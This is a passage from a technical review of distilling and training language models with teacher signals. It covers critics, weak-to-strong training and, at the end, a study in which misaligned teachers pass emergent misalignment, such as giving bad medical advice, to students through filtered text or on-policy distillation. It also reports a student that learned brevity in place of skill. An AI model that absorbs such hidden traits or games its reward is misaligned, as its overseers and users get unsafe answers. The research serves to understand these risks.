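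The critic loses much of the information in the large model's judgments. A low value can mean that the large model scores the approach poorly, or that it would score the approach well but the student usually carries it out badly. The critic is also reliable only for the kind of text the student was writing when the critic last trained. It still reproduces the large model's systematic errors. If the large model overrates long answers, the critic learns to give high values to openings that lead to long answers, and the student gets credit for those openings before the response has become long.

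### Why the teacher's values don't fit the student

It would be convenient to skip this training and let the large model supply the values directly, but a teacher's values assume that the teacher finishes the response. Suppose a problem has a hard approach and an easy one, with these chances of reaching the right answer:

| | If the teacher finishes | If the student finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard approach | 80% | 20% |
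| Easy approach | 70% | 50% |

A student that picks each approach half the time succeeds in 35% of its attempts. By its own values, the hard approach has an advantage of −0.15 and the easy one +0.15, so training moves it to the easy approach and its success rate rises towards 50%. By the teacher's values, the average is 75%, so the hard approach has an advantage of +0.05 and the easy one −0.05. Training on those advantages would move the student to the hard approach and lower its success rate to 20%.

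The harm comes from bootstrapping. If the trainer uses the teacher's 75% only as a baseline and lets the student finish, the hard approach averages 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55 and the easy one averages 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25. The easy approach still scores 0.30 higher, and the average gradient is the same as with the student's own values. The implicit reward of a preference-trained teacher has a related risk, because the value difference inside its log-ratio is calculated as if the best policy will write the rest.

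The student's values also have a weakness, because they reflect only what the student can do now. With practice, it might learn to solve 60% of problems by the hard approach, but it won't get that practice if it stops trying that approach. The teacher's values could steer it towards a better long-run choice, though it would fail more often in the meantime.

Evidence from real models supports the distinction. In *When to Follow the Teacher*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) took 512 responses by a 1.7-billion-parameter student and found the token in each where it disagreed most with a 4-billion-parameter teacher. They replaced that token with the teacher's preferred token and let the student finish. The answer changed from wrong to right in 9.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.8%. At random positions, the figures were 6.9% and 8.0%. Some of these changes are probably chance, since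 regenerating the rest of a solution can change its answer, and the results include no control for that. Still, if the teacher's preferred tokens generally suited the student, they should have helped more often than they harmed.

Sabbaghi and colleagues then changed forward-KL distillation so that it follows the teacher only where that helps. They weight each of the teacher's preferred tokens by its advantage under the student, $A^{\pi_\theta}$:

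$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_T}\big[A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t, v)\, \log \pi_\theta(v \mid s_t)\big]$$

The gradient treats the advantage as a constant. In the example above, this would discourage the hard approach even if the teacher chose it nine times out of ten. The method needs no critic. It estimates the objective from the student's own responses and their final rewards. After a success, training reinforces the student's tokens, most strongly those the teacher favours, and pushes down the teacher's alternatives. After a failure, it does the reverse. A cap of 4 on the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's keeps rare tokens from dominating. With the same models, the percentages of correct answers were:

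| Training | Open-Thoughts, held-out problems | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 14.7 |
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 71.8 | 22.3 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 72.0 | 32.6 |
| Distillation plus outcome reward (KDRL) | 72.8 | 25.0 |
| Distillation weighted by the student's advantage | 78.4 | 35.0 |

The 2.4-point lead on AIME is worth less than one problem, so the held-out problems are better evidence. Simply adding an outcome reward to distillation is not a reliable fix, since this combination (the fourth row) did worse on AIME than distillation alone. Sabbaghi and colleagues also prove that, for any weighting of the two terms, there is a two-step task in which a small update on the sum makes the student worse even though the teacher is better than the student.

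The value of a partial solution depends on which model wrote it as well as on which model continues it. In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026), a teacher solved 57.8% of problems from the start but 53.7% when it had to continue students' unfinished solutions. Reinforcement learning on these unfinished solutions made the teacher better at continuing them but worse at solving problems alone. The best scorer also depends on the student when whole responses are scored. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) trained several small language models with the same set of public reward models, and the reward model that gave the best results varied between language models.

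### Values read off the teacher's logits

Fan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *KETCHUP*, take the teacher's values anyway, in a form that needs no critic. They follow earlier work in treating the teacher's logit for a token, $q(s_t, y_t)$, as its Q-value, the total reward to expect after choosing it. The reward for a token is then its logit minus the highest logit at the next prefix:

$$r_t = q(s_t, y_t) - \max_v q(s_{t+1}, v)$$

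When these rewards add up over the rest of a response, most terms pair off, leaving the first token's logit minus a shortfall for every later token:

$$G_t = q(s_t, y_t) - \sum_{i > t} \Big[\max_v q(s_i, v) - q(s_i, y_i)\Big]$$

The shortfall is zero where the student writes the teacher's favourite token and positive elsewhere. In a long response, the sum is very noisy because it contains many random terms. KETCHUP divides the response into blocks of $K$ tokens and counts only every $K$th shortfall. This reduces the noise but ignores most of the places where the student departs from the teacher's favourite token. The estimate is unbiased only if the student always writes that token, so the method works best for a student that already resembles its teacher.

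The teacher was a FLAN-T5 model with 3 billion parameters, and the student was a T5 model with 250 million that had first trained on the teacher's text. The tests were news summaries, English–Dutch translation and school mathematics:

| Method | Summaries, ROUGE-L | Translation, BLEU | GSM8K, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the teacher's text | 26.67 | 22.09 | 20.02 |
| Every shortfall counts ($K = 1$) | 28.56 | 22.72 | 25.21 |
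| $K = 2$ | 28.89 | 22.93 | 25.32 |
| $K = 8$ | 28.76 | 22.95 | 25.71 |
| $K = 16$ | 28.51 | 22.94 | 25.47 |
| Teacher | 33.79 | 25.36 | 40.71 |

The blocks improved every score slightly at $K = 2$ and $K = 8$. The gain on GSM8K was half a point, or about seven problems out of 1,319, which chance could easily produce. The gain in stability is more convincing. With a student of 800 million parameters, training was erratic at $K = 1$ and much smoother with blocks. Larger blocks cut the noise further but increased the bias, and at $K = 16$ the summaries were slightly worse than with no blocks.

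### How large a critic has to be

Predicting one number is easier than writing a solution, which suggests that a critic could be smaller than its policy. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) paired a critic of 0.6 billion parameters with a policy of 8 billion. The policy improved, but less than it did with a full-size critic.

Adding a second small critic and averaging the two critics' predictions barely helped at first, because both started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, so their predictions were nearly identical. Liu and colleagues then divided the responses to each prompt between the critics, so that both trained on every prompt but on different responses. Their predictions then differed enough for the average to be better than either. A 14-billion-parameter policy did better with two 1.7-billion-parameter critics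 than with a full-size critic, and training used 20% less peak memory and took about 20 seconds less per step.

The final method improved on ordinary PPO by more than 6% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and about 3% for policies of 8 and 14 billion. Only part of this gain comes from better value estimates. The method also ignores tokens at which the critics agree closely, on the assumption that there is little to learn from them. In one setting with heavy data reuse, this step alone added about six points.

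Smaller critics have also worked in other experiments. *HiPER* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter agent for simulated household tasks stayed competitive when trained with a moderately smaller critic. In the VETTA experiments, a critic that kept only the first 2 of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's 28 layers produced better agents than the full critic on household and shopping tasks, and cut the time spent on the critic by roughly 87% and 91%, respectively.

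In software engineering, by contrast, larger critics did better. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) used critics to choose among an agent's possible next steps, without training the agent. It solved 16.2% of tasks with no critic, 20.2% and 21.0% with critics of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and 22.8% and 26.8% with critics of 72 and 70 billion. The researchers had tuned the settings for the critic that did best, which may exaggerate its lead. The size a critic needs plausibly depends on how difficult the judgement is. Judging whether a simulated agent is nearer to finding an apple is probably easier than judging whether a change to a large program will work.

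A weak student can also make its own critic less accurate. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) studied reinforcement learning outside language models, where "actor" means the policy. Smaller actors generally performed worse, and their critics overfitted. The researchers identify poor data collection as a main cause and attribute it to critics that underestimate value. Something similar could happen to a small language model that solves a type of problem once in a hundred attempts. Its critic would train almost entirely on failures and might undervalue promising openings. Mastikhina and colleagues explored ways to correct the underestimation. Giving the critic examples of success from a larger teacher might also help, but their experiments don't test that.

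Few studies have directly tested using a large model to estimate values for a small policy. The closest precedent is InstructGPT, for which OpenAI used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model to train policies of every size, including one with 1.3 billion parameters. OpenAI also initialized the value functions from this reward model, so the smallest policy learned with a critic more than four times its size. Reward models with 175 billion parameters had the potential for lower error, but their training was less stable, which made them worse starting points for a critic. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter reward models led to policies as strong as those trained with the larger ones. This is weak evidence against very large critics, but it doesn't show whether the 1.3-billion-parameter policy would have done as well with a critic of its own size. A proper test would keep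 a small student and a large scorer fixed and vary only the critic, and none of these studies does so.

A small critic can be given better information without being made larger. *Le Critique* gives the critic a reference solution that the policy can't see, and Wei and colleagues do the same in their mathematics experiments. This adds no bias to the baseline if, given the prefix, the extra information is independent of the student's next token. A larger model could write the reference solution. The critic would still learn from the student's own successes and failures, so its values would remain the student's.

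### Values the student already holds

The student's hidden states may already contain most of what a critic needs. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) fit a linear regression that predicts the policy's average success rate on a prompt. Its inputs are the average hidden state over the last tokens of the prompt, the average over the last tokens of the reasoning, and measures of the model's uncertainty. Fitting the regression leaves the network unchanged, so the prediction can't interfere with the choice of tokens.

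A response's baseline can't come from a prediction that uses the response itself. If the prediction were perfect, the reward minus the baseline would always be zero, and the student would learn nothing. Choi and colleagues avoid this by sampling two responses to each prompt and taking each one's baseline from the other. GRPO typically needs more responses per prompt to get a good average. For the same total number of responses, sampling two per prompt instead of eight covers four times as many different prompts, which Choi and colleagues show makes the gradient less noisy.

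Across policies from 1.5 to 120 billion parameters, the regression was competitive with a separate critic as large as the policy, and often more accurate. The comparison favored the regression, which could use a full response while the critic had only the prompt. In training on six kinds of task with equal computation, it beat DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO. But it gives one value per prompt, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. It reduces noise as a critic does, but it doesn't divide credit among tokens, which a teacher's token scores could do.

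### Training without a critic

Many developers have dropped critics. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, lists RLOO, ReMax, GRPO and GSPO as methods that compete well without one. According to *Le Critique*, developers made this shift because a critic is a second model to train and maintain, and because critic-free methods often do better when the critic fits poorly. Token-level credit can still be assigned without a critic. ARCA applies when training adjusts only a small set of added parameters, and it weights each token by how much those parameters change the model's hidden state at that token. In a small test, this was competitive with simpler weightings.

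Whether a critic pays depends largely on how many responses go into each update. Wei and colleagues approximate how closely an estimated gradient points in the true direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of responses in the batch, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the best alignment that unlimited data could give. A critic usually lowers the noise, but if the trainer bootstraps from it, its errors lower $c$ as well. With invented numbers:

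| Responses per update | With a critic ($c = 0.8$, $\nu = 100$) | Without a critic ($c = 1$, $\nu = 1{,}000$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 1,500 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Their training runs, more than 1,200 in all, mostly follow this pattern. When a 3-billion-parameter model learned mathematics, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at 4 or 16 responses per update, and GRPO led or tied at 1,024 or more. When a 4-billion-parameter model learned long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 or 512 responses, and the methods tied at 2,048. The terminal results come from one training run per setting. In simple control problems, the crossover came at much larger batches when tasks were longer. In one case it moved from 4 attempts per update to 65,536.

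When the critic's computation is counted, PPO loses its advantage over GRPO only with the largest batches. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 responses per update matched GRPO with 512 using about a quarter of the computation (91 GPU hours against 342). At 2,048 responses, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation. Wei and colleagues did not vary the size of the policy or the critic, and their rewards came from automatic checks. They do list AI judges among the things that increase the resources needed for each response, and a large model that scores every response from a small student is such a judge. The more resources each response takes, the more worthwhile it is to train a critic to learn from it.

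## Reversing the direction: small models supervising larger ones

The most capable model has no larger model to learn from, so any signal that corrects it has to come from a less capable source, such as a smaller model or a person. Researchers call this weak-to-strong training. In this section, the teacher is the smaller model and the student is the larger one. If the student ends up better than its teacher, researchers call the result weak-to-strong generalization.

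### Learning from a weak model's labels

The standard experiment comes from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model then trained on those labels, mistakes included. A copy of the larger model trained on correct labels instead, to show how well it could do with perfect supervision. The result is usually given as the performance gap recovered:

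$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy with correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers but sometimes more than 40% from teachers closer to their own size. The results were worst for reward modelling, the task closest to alignment, which involved predicting which of several ChatGPT responses people preferred. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%,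 even when teacher and student were fairly close in size.

A student can beat its teacher because pretraining has already taught it much of what the task requires, so the labels only have to indicate which task it is. But it can also learn to predict the teacher's mistakes. In reward modelling with a large gap between the models, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. None of their methods worked on every kind of task.

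### Steering a large model while it writes

A small model can also provide token-level signals, and these are more useful if the small model exists in two versions, before and after fine-tuning. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, used such a pair to steer a large model that had only gone through pretraining. With $\pi_{\text{large}}$ for the large model, they drew each token from

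$$\pi(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{large}}(v \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{small, tuned}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{small, untuned}}(v \mid s)}$$

In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model has learned to answer with a place but has not learned the right one. The large model has learned the right place but is as likely to continue with the year. The ratio favours places over years, and the large model's probabilities favour the right place. Across three model families, this combination achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model has over a small one, as judged by GPT-4.

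The method requires all three models to share a vocabulary. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed this requirement by scoring stretches of text instead of changing the probability of each token. The large model writes several continuations of a partial response, each a few tokens long. The small pair scores each continuation by the sum of its log-ratios, and the search extends the best ones. As with the implicit rewards of preference-trained models, the running sum estimates how promising an unfinished response is, so the search needs no separate value function.

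Small models that won only about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo still improved much stronger ones. Length-adjusted win rates rose from 34.4% to 37.9% for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and from 16.0% to 20.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which outsiders can use only as a service. The large models did not change, so the small pair had to be used for every response.

### Why a weak teacher's change can help

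If the student is already better than its teacher, successful on-policy distillation makes it worse. The small teacher's final probabilities reflect what it learned in training and also the limits of its size, and the student copies both.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, therefore train the student only on how reinforcement learning changed the teacher. Their method, Direct-OPD, was mentioned earlier as a way to keep a student's own habits. Each token's reward is $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_T$ is now the small teacher after reinforcement learning and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before it. As before, the ideal student's policy is proportional to $\pi_0\,(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})^{1/\alpha}$, where $\pi_0$ is the student's starting policy and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting from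 it.

Consider an invented case with two possible tokens and $\alpha = 1$:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before its training | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Teacher after its training | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| Student before | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Student multiplied by the ratio | 0.525 | 0.600 |
| Ideal student, rescaled to add up to one | 0.47 | 0.53 |

A student that imitated the teacher would stop at 0.40 for token B. If the student had started at 0.70, imitation would lower it to 0.40, whereas the ratio would raise it to 0.86. Doubling $\alpha$ weakens this effect, so the student in the table would reach only 0.41.

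With $\alpha = 1$, applying the formula at each prefix gives the same probabilities as the method of Mitchell and colleagues. But Direct-OPD trains the student to match these probabilities, so the student can run without the small models afterwards.

The ratio does not account for the student's existing ability. The student will move towards token B even if B was a sensible choice for the teacher only because the teacher could not have carried out the approach that begins with A.

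### A 7-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher

In the main experiment, the teacher was JustRL-1.5B and the reference was R1-Distill-1.5B, its version from before reinforcement learning. The larger R1-Distill-7B scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and its teacher only 51.3%. Ordinary on-policy distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. Training on the teacher's change raised it to 63.1%. Feng and colleagues repeated this with two Qwen3 students:

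| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B teacher, through reinforcement learning | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| R1-Distill-7B, through Direct-OPD | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, through Direct-OPD | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, through Direct-OPD | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |

The 4-billion-parameter student is the most striking case, because it started more than 20 points above its teacher on both contests and still improved. The Qwen3 students also came from a different model family, and their likely tokens overlapped less with the teacher's than R1-Distill-7B's did. This supports the view that they learned a direction of change rather than copying the teacher.

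The method can also save computation. 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 GPUs for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and about 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. Transferring the small model's change to the larger one added about 4 hours on 8 GPUs. For the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the larger model scored higher with this transfer than when it was trained directly.

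The reward is reliable only on text that the teacher can judge. Feng and colleagues limited training responses to 2,000 tokens. After 40 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8% on the two contests, compared with 45.6% when the limit was 6,000. Feng and colleagues suspect that late in a long response, the student's text is so unlike anything the small models would write that the ratio becomes large but meaningless.

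In some runs, a higher average reward came with lower student accuracy, and the best $\alpha$ differed from pair to pair. One reason is that the size of the log-ratio depends on how much the teacher's own training changed it, which is unrelated to the student. The final method therefore adjusts $\alpha$ by 1% at each step, raising it when the average reward is positive and lowering it when the average is negative.

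### Other pairs of small models

In July 2026, the month in which Direct-OPD appeared, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, proposed a close relative, W2S-OPD. They build an artificial teacher by adding the difference between two small models' logits to those of the student's starting version, then train the student towards it with reverse KL:

$$\pi_{\text{target}}(v \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_0(v \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_+(v \mid s)}{\pi_-(v \mid s)}\right)^{w}$$

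Here $\pi_+$ is the better small model, $\pi_-$ is the worse one, and $w$ is a fixed weight. With $w = 1/\alpha$, the target at each prefix is the ideal student of Direct-OPD. Reward extrapolation with a large teacher has the same form, except that here both models in the ratio are smaller than the student.

What is new is the choice of pairs. Besides a model before and after reinforcement learning, Yu and colleagues tried two ordinary models of different sizes, and a single model that saw a correct hint in one case and a wrong hint in the other. The student was Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode. The scores are averages over four mathematics contests and three programming benchmarks:

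| | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| Imitating a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Pair: 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Pair: 4B and 0.6B models | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Pair: 4B model with correct and wrong hints | 18.4 | 58.7 |

The largest gain came from a teacher that was smaller than the student but much better at the task. After reinforcement learning, this 4-billion-parameter model scored 48.8% in mathematics, almost three times the student's score before training. The student ended up three points above it, which imitation did not achieve. In the last two rows, every source of the signal was weaker than the student, and the gains were much smaller. The pair that uses hints also requires a known solution to each problem, so it can't be used where nobody has the answers.

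### Letting an answer key decide the direction

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, September 2026) gives the small teacher a more limited role. Its method, OPRD, is ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers, and the teacher's change only affects the size of each update.

Let $g_t$ be the usual policy gradient for the student's logits at a token, and $d_t$ the direction in which the teacher's training moved its own logits there, scaled to length one. OPRD replaces the gradient with

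$$\tilde{g}_t = g_t + \lambda\, (d_t \cdot g_t)\, d_t$$

With the default $\lambda$ of 0.5, a gradient component of 0.2 along the teacher's direction becomes 0.3. A component of −0.2, which occurs when the outcome favours moving against the teacher's change, becomes −0.3. The rest of the gradient stays the same. The teacher can therefore strengthen an update in either direction, but cannot reverse it or create one where the original gradient is zero. Training phases in this strengthening gradually for updates that oppose the teacher's change, because they are less reliable while the student is still weak.

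Park and colleagues compared the methods with 4-billion-parameter teachers and 8-billion-parameter students on AIME 2024, on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars called Knights and Knaves, and on a string manipulation task:

| | AIME 2024 | Knights and Knaves | String manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 42.5 | 57.5 | 32.0 |
| Student before training | 25.6 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only (GRPO) | 46.6 | 54.2 | 35.5 |
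| On-policy distillation | 46.9 | 55.0 | 35.1 |
| Direct-OPD | 35.0 | 49.2 | 29.2 |
| W2S-OPD | 53.0 | 59.5 | 35.2 |
| OPRD | 66.9 | 73.3 | 42.2 |

The scores after training are averages of five measurements taken during the run, so they depend on how fast a method learns as well as on its final result. OPRD beats GRPO by 7 to 20 points, and this is the fairest comparison because both methods use the answer key. OPRD's lead over Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD comes partly from the answer key, which those two methods do not use.

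Direct-OPD did worse here than plain imitation and stayed below the teacher on all three tasks. This does not contradict the earlier results, because the students started far below their teachers and so had much to gain from imitation, and the comparison used published settings, though the best settings vary between pairs. But W2S-OPD, which has the same ideal student at each prefix, did much better on the same tasks. Training details evidently matter a great deal, and a developer without an answer key would have trouble getting them right.

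Another weakness appeared on a puzzle called Color Cube. Reinforcement learning had made the teacher's responses much shorter, so the ratio strongly rewarded brevity as well as skill. The student quickly learned to write briefly and then stalled at 52.5%. When Park and colleagues took the reference from step 30 of the teacher's training, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%. They could distinguish the side effect from the skill because they had test scores.

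They also ran the method in the usual direction, with a larger teacher:

| | AIME 2024: 8B teacher, 1.7B student | Knights and Knaves: 8B teacher, 0.6B student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.3 | 64.5 |
| Student before training | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only (GRPO) | 18.9 | 20.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 29.8 | 20.2 |
| Distillation plus outcome reward (KDRL) | 25.3 | 33.7 |
| OPRD | 33.6 | 49.4 |

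OPRD did best again, but on the same puzzles with Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, it stayed below 20% while on-policy distillation reached 40.5%. Most of this student's responses were invalid, so all the responses to a prompt often received the same reward. The gradient was then zero, and OPRD had nothing to strengthen. A student that almost never succeeds needs a signal that comes from the teacher's probabilities themselves, which on-policy distillation provides.

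### Reward models without an answer key

Preferences between chat responses have no answer key. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong reward model trained on a weak one's labels still works on preferences from other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules. They trained a weak reward model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on half of one dataset, used it to label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter student on those labels. They then tested both models on pairs from all three datasets in that category.

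With the simplest training, the student was more accurate than its teacher in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, though sometimes by less than a point. Its accuracy relative to a strong model with correct labels was less encouraging. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points:

| Training method | Same dataset | Other datasets | Part of the shortfall on other datasets due to weak labels |
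|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 1.01 | 6.37 | 1.15 |
| With added confidence loss | 1.56 | 6.27 | 1.05 |
| SEAM | 8.73 | 8.05 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 | 5.45 | 0.23 |

In SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose its labels. Le and colleagues' method, ANCHOR, penalizes the student when its hidden states move away from those of its pretrained version. On average, ANCHOR nearly eliminated the harm from weak labels, but one student trained with it was still 2.6 points less accurate than its weak teacher on another dataset.

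About 5.2 points of the shortfall on other datasets remained even with correct labels. The teacher's weakness therefore mattered less than the difference between sets of preferences, a problem that better supervision of the original task would not solve.

The study also shows that the usual measure, performance gap recovered, can be misleading when the gap is small. In one case, a student beat its teacher by 0.82 points and scored about 1,000%, because training on correct labels would have improved on the teacher by less than 0.1 points. The high percentages in this study therefore do not show that the poor results at OpenAI have been overcome.

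### Passing on a weak model's preferences

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses a weak model to write training responses for a strong one, whereas reward models only judge text. Its method, ConG, first trains the weak model on preferences with DPO. The versions from before and after DPO then generate responses together, favouring tokens that DPO made more likely and excluding tokens that the trained version gives a very low probability. The strong model trains on these responses, and then on preference pairs in which the weak models' response is always treated as better than the strong model's own.

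The comparison included WeakTeacher, a 2025 method by Tao and Li that aligns a strong model with feedback from a weak one, and WSPO, which uses the weak model's log-ratio as a training target for the strong model. The figures are averages of four win rates from two instruction-following benchmarks:

| | Qwen2.5: 3B teacher, 7B student | Llama 3: 3B teacher, 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 35.2 | 26.5 |
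| Weak model after preference training | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Strong model trained on the weak model's text | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| WSPO | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| WeakTeacher | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| ConG | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Weak feedback helped in both families, and ConG improved on it by about nine points. WSPO, the closest counterpart to Direct-OPD in the table, made both students worse. WSPO was a baseline in a study of a competing method, and its own developers might have tuned it better. Even so, the result suggests that success with a teacher's change in mathematics does not carry over automatically.

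The second row limits what the successes demonstrate. After preference training, the weak models scored higher than the strong ones did at the start, so "weak" again described their size more than their performance. ConG assumes that the weak models' response is always the better one, and here that was probably true most of the time. If the student already behaved better than its teachers, ConG would train it to prefer worse responses. The gains also shrank as the difference in ability grew, and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher helped a 7-billion-parameter student less than a 7-billion-parameter teacher did.

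### Assumptions that mathematics satisfies and alignment may not

As with a larger teacher, training in mathematics made the small teacher better at solving problems because a program rewarded it for correct answers. When people cannot check an answer and choose the more confident one, the teacher learns their error during training, so comparing it with its earlier version does not remove the error.

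The small teacher must also understand the student's text. A 1.5-billion-parameter model can apparently follow enough of a 7-billion-parameter model's algebra for its ratios to be useful, at least over the first 2,000 tokens. Its ratios may not be useful when the text contains a subtle deception or a plan whose consequences it cannot foresee. Feng and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it can fail wherever the teacher's change is not meaningful on the student's text.

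Test answers helped the models, and also let the researchers discover that longer responses did harm, that a higher reward could come with lower accuracy, and that one student model was learning to give short responses instead of solving a puzzle. The reward alone did not show these problems. A developer training a model to be honest might have no independent test that would reveal such a failure.

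There is a mathematical guarantee for learning from weak labels, but it has similar limits. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves for regression, the prediction of numerical values, that

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{disagreement between student and teacher}$$

If the teacher's average squared error is 0.30 and the student still differs from the teacher's labels by 0.10 on the same measure after training, the student's error is at most 0.20. This holds if the functions the student can express include the truth and form a convex set (any average of two of them is also in the set). Training finds the function in that set closest to the teacher's labels, so whatever the student fails to match must be error in the labels.

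The guarantee is therefore most useful when the student cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes. A student that can reproduce them may match the teacher's labels perfectly, which leaves no disagreement and so no guaranteed improvement. A consistent preference for flattering or confident answers is easy to reproduce, unlike random mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with human supervisors, because future models will probably represent human behaviour well enough to imitate human errors.

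## What else the student inherits from the teacher

A weak teacher's consistent errors appear in its labels, where somebody might notice them, but a model can also acquire traits from another model through text that shows no sign of them. Researchers call this subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, as described in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). A teacher with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a student fine-tuned on those numbers developed the same preference. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher, even though filters had removed every visible trace of the trait.

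On-policy distillation might seem to prevent a bad teacher from passing on harmful behavior, because the teacher only scores text that the student writes. A well-behaved student rarely writes anything harmful, so the teacher has little harmful text to reward.

The reward formula gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose the student is a copy of the teacher from before its harmful training. At the first update, each token's log-ratio measures how much that training changed the token's probability. If the training raised the probability of "definitely" in a reply about gardening from 0.05 to 0.10, the student receives a reward of +0.69 for writing the word. The word is harmless, but the update moves the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's moved, and those parameters also produce the student's medical advice.

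### A misaligned teacher that writes nothing

Askin and colleagues tested this with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They made each teacher by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on one narrow kind of harmful response, such as bad medical advice. The 12 kinds combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). The teachers also misbehaved well outside the area they were trained on, an effect called emergent misalignment that often follows such narrow training.

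The student was the original chat model. Askin and colleagues trained it on 240 harmless prompts from 29 subject areas, using one of three methods: fine-tuning on the teacher's responses, the sampled-token version of on-policy distillation, or full-distribution matching. In full-distribution matching, the student also trained on the teacher's responses but learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. For the two methods that used the teacher's responses, another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, removed any that looked misaligned or incoherent.

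Gemini-2.5-Flash also judged the finished students. It counted an answer as misaligned if the answer was coherent but clearly failed to be safe, truthful and helpful. The original Llama-3.1-8B model gave such answers 6.7% of the time and the misaligned teachers 83.3%. The students fell in between:

| Training method | Misaligned answers, varied prompts (%) | Misaligned answers, mathematics prompts (%) |
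|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Full-distribution matching | 71.5 | 31.8 |

With varied prompts, on-policy distillation moved the student 79% of the way from the original model to the teacher. This method passed on more misalignment than training the student on the teacher's filtered text did.

Those figures cover only advice and critique, in medicine and sport. Rates over all 12 kinds of test prompt are lower, but the pattern is the same for three model families:

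| Model | Teacher (%) | Fine-tuning (%) | On-policy distillation (%) | Full-distribution matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
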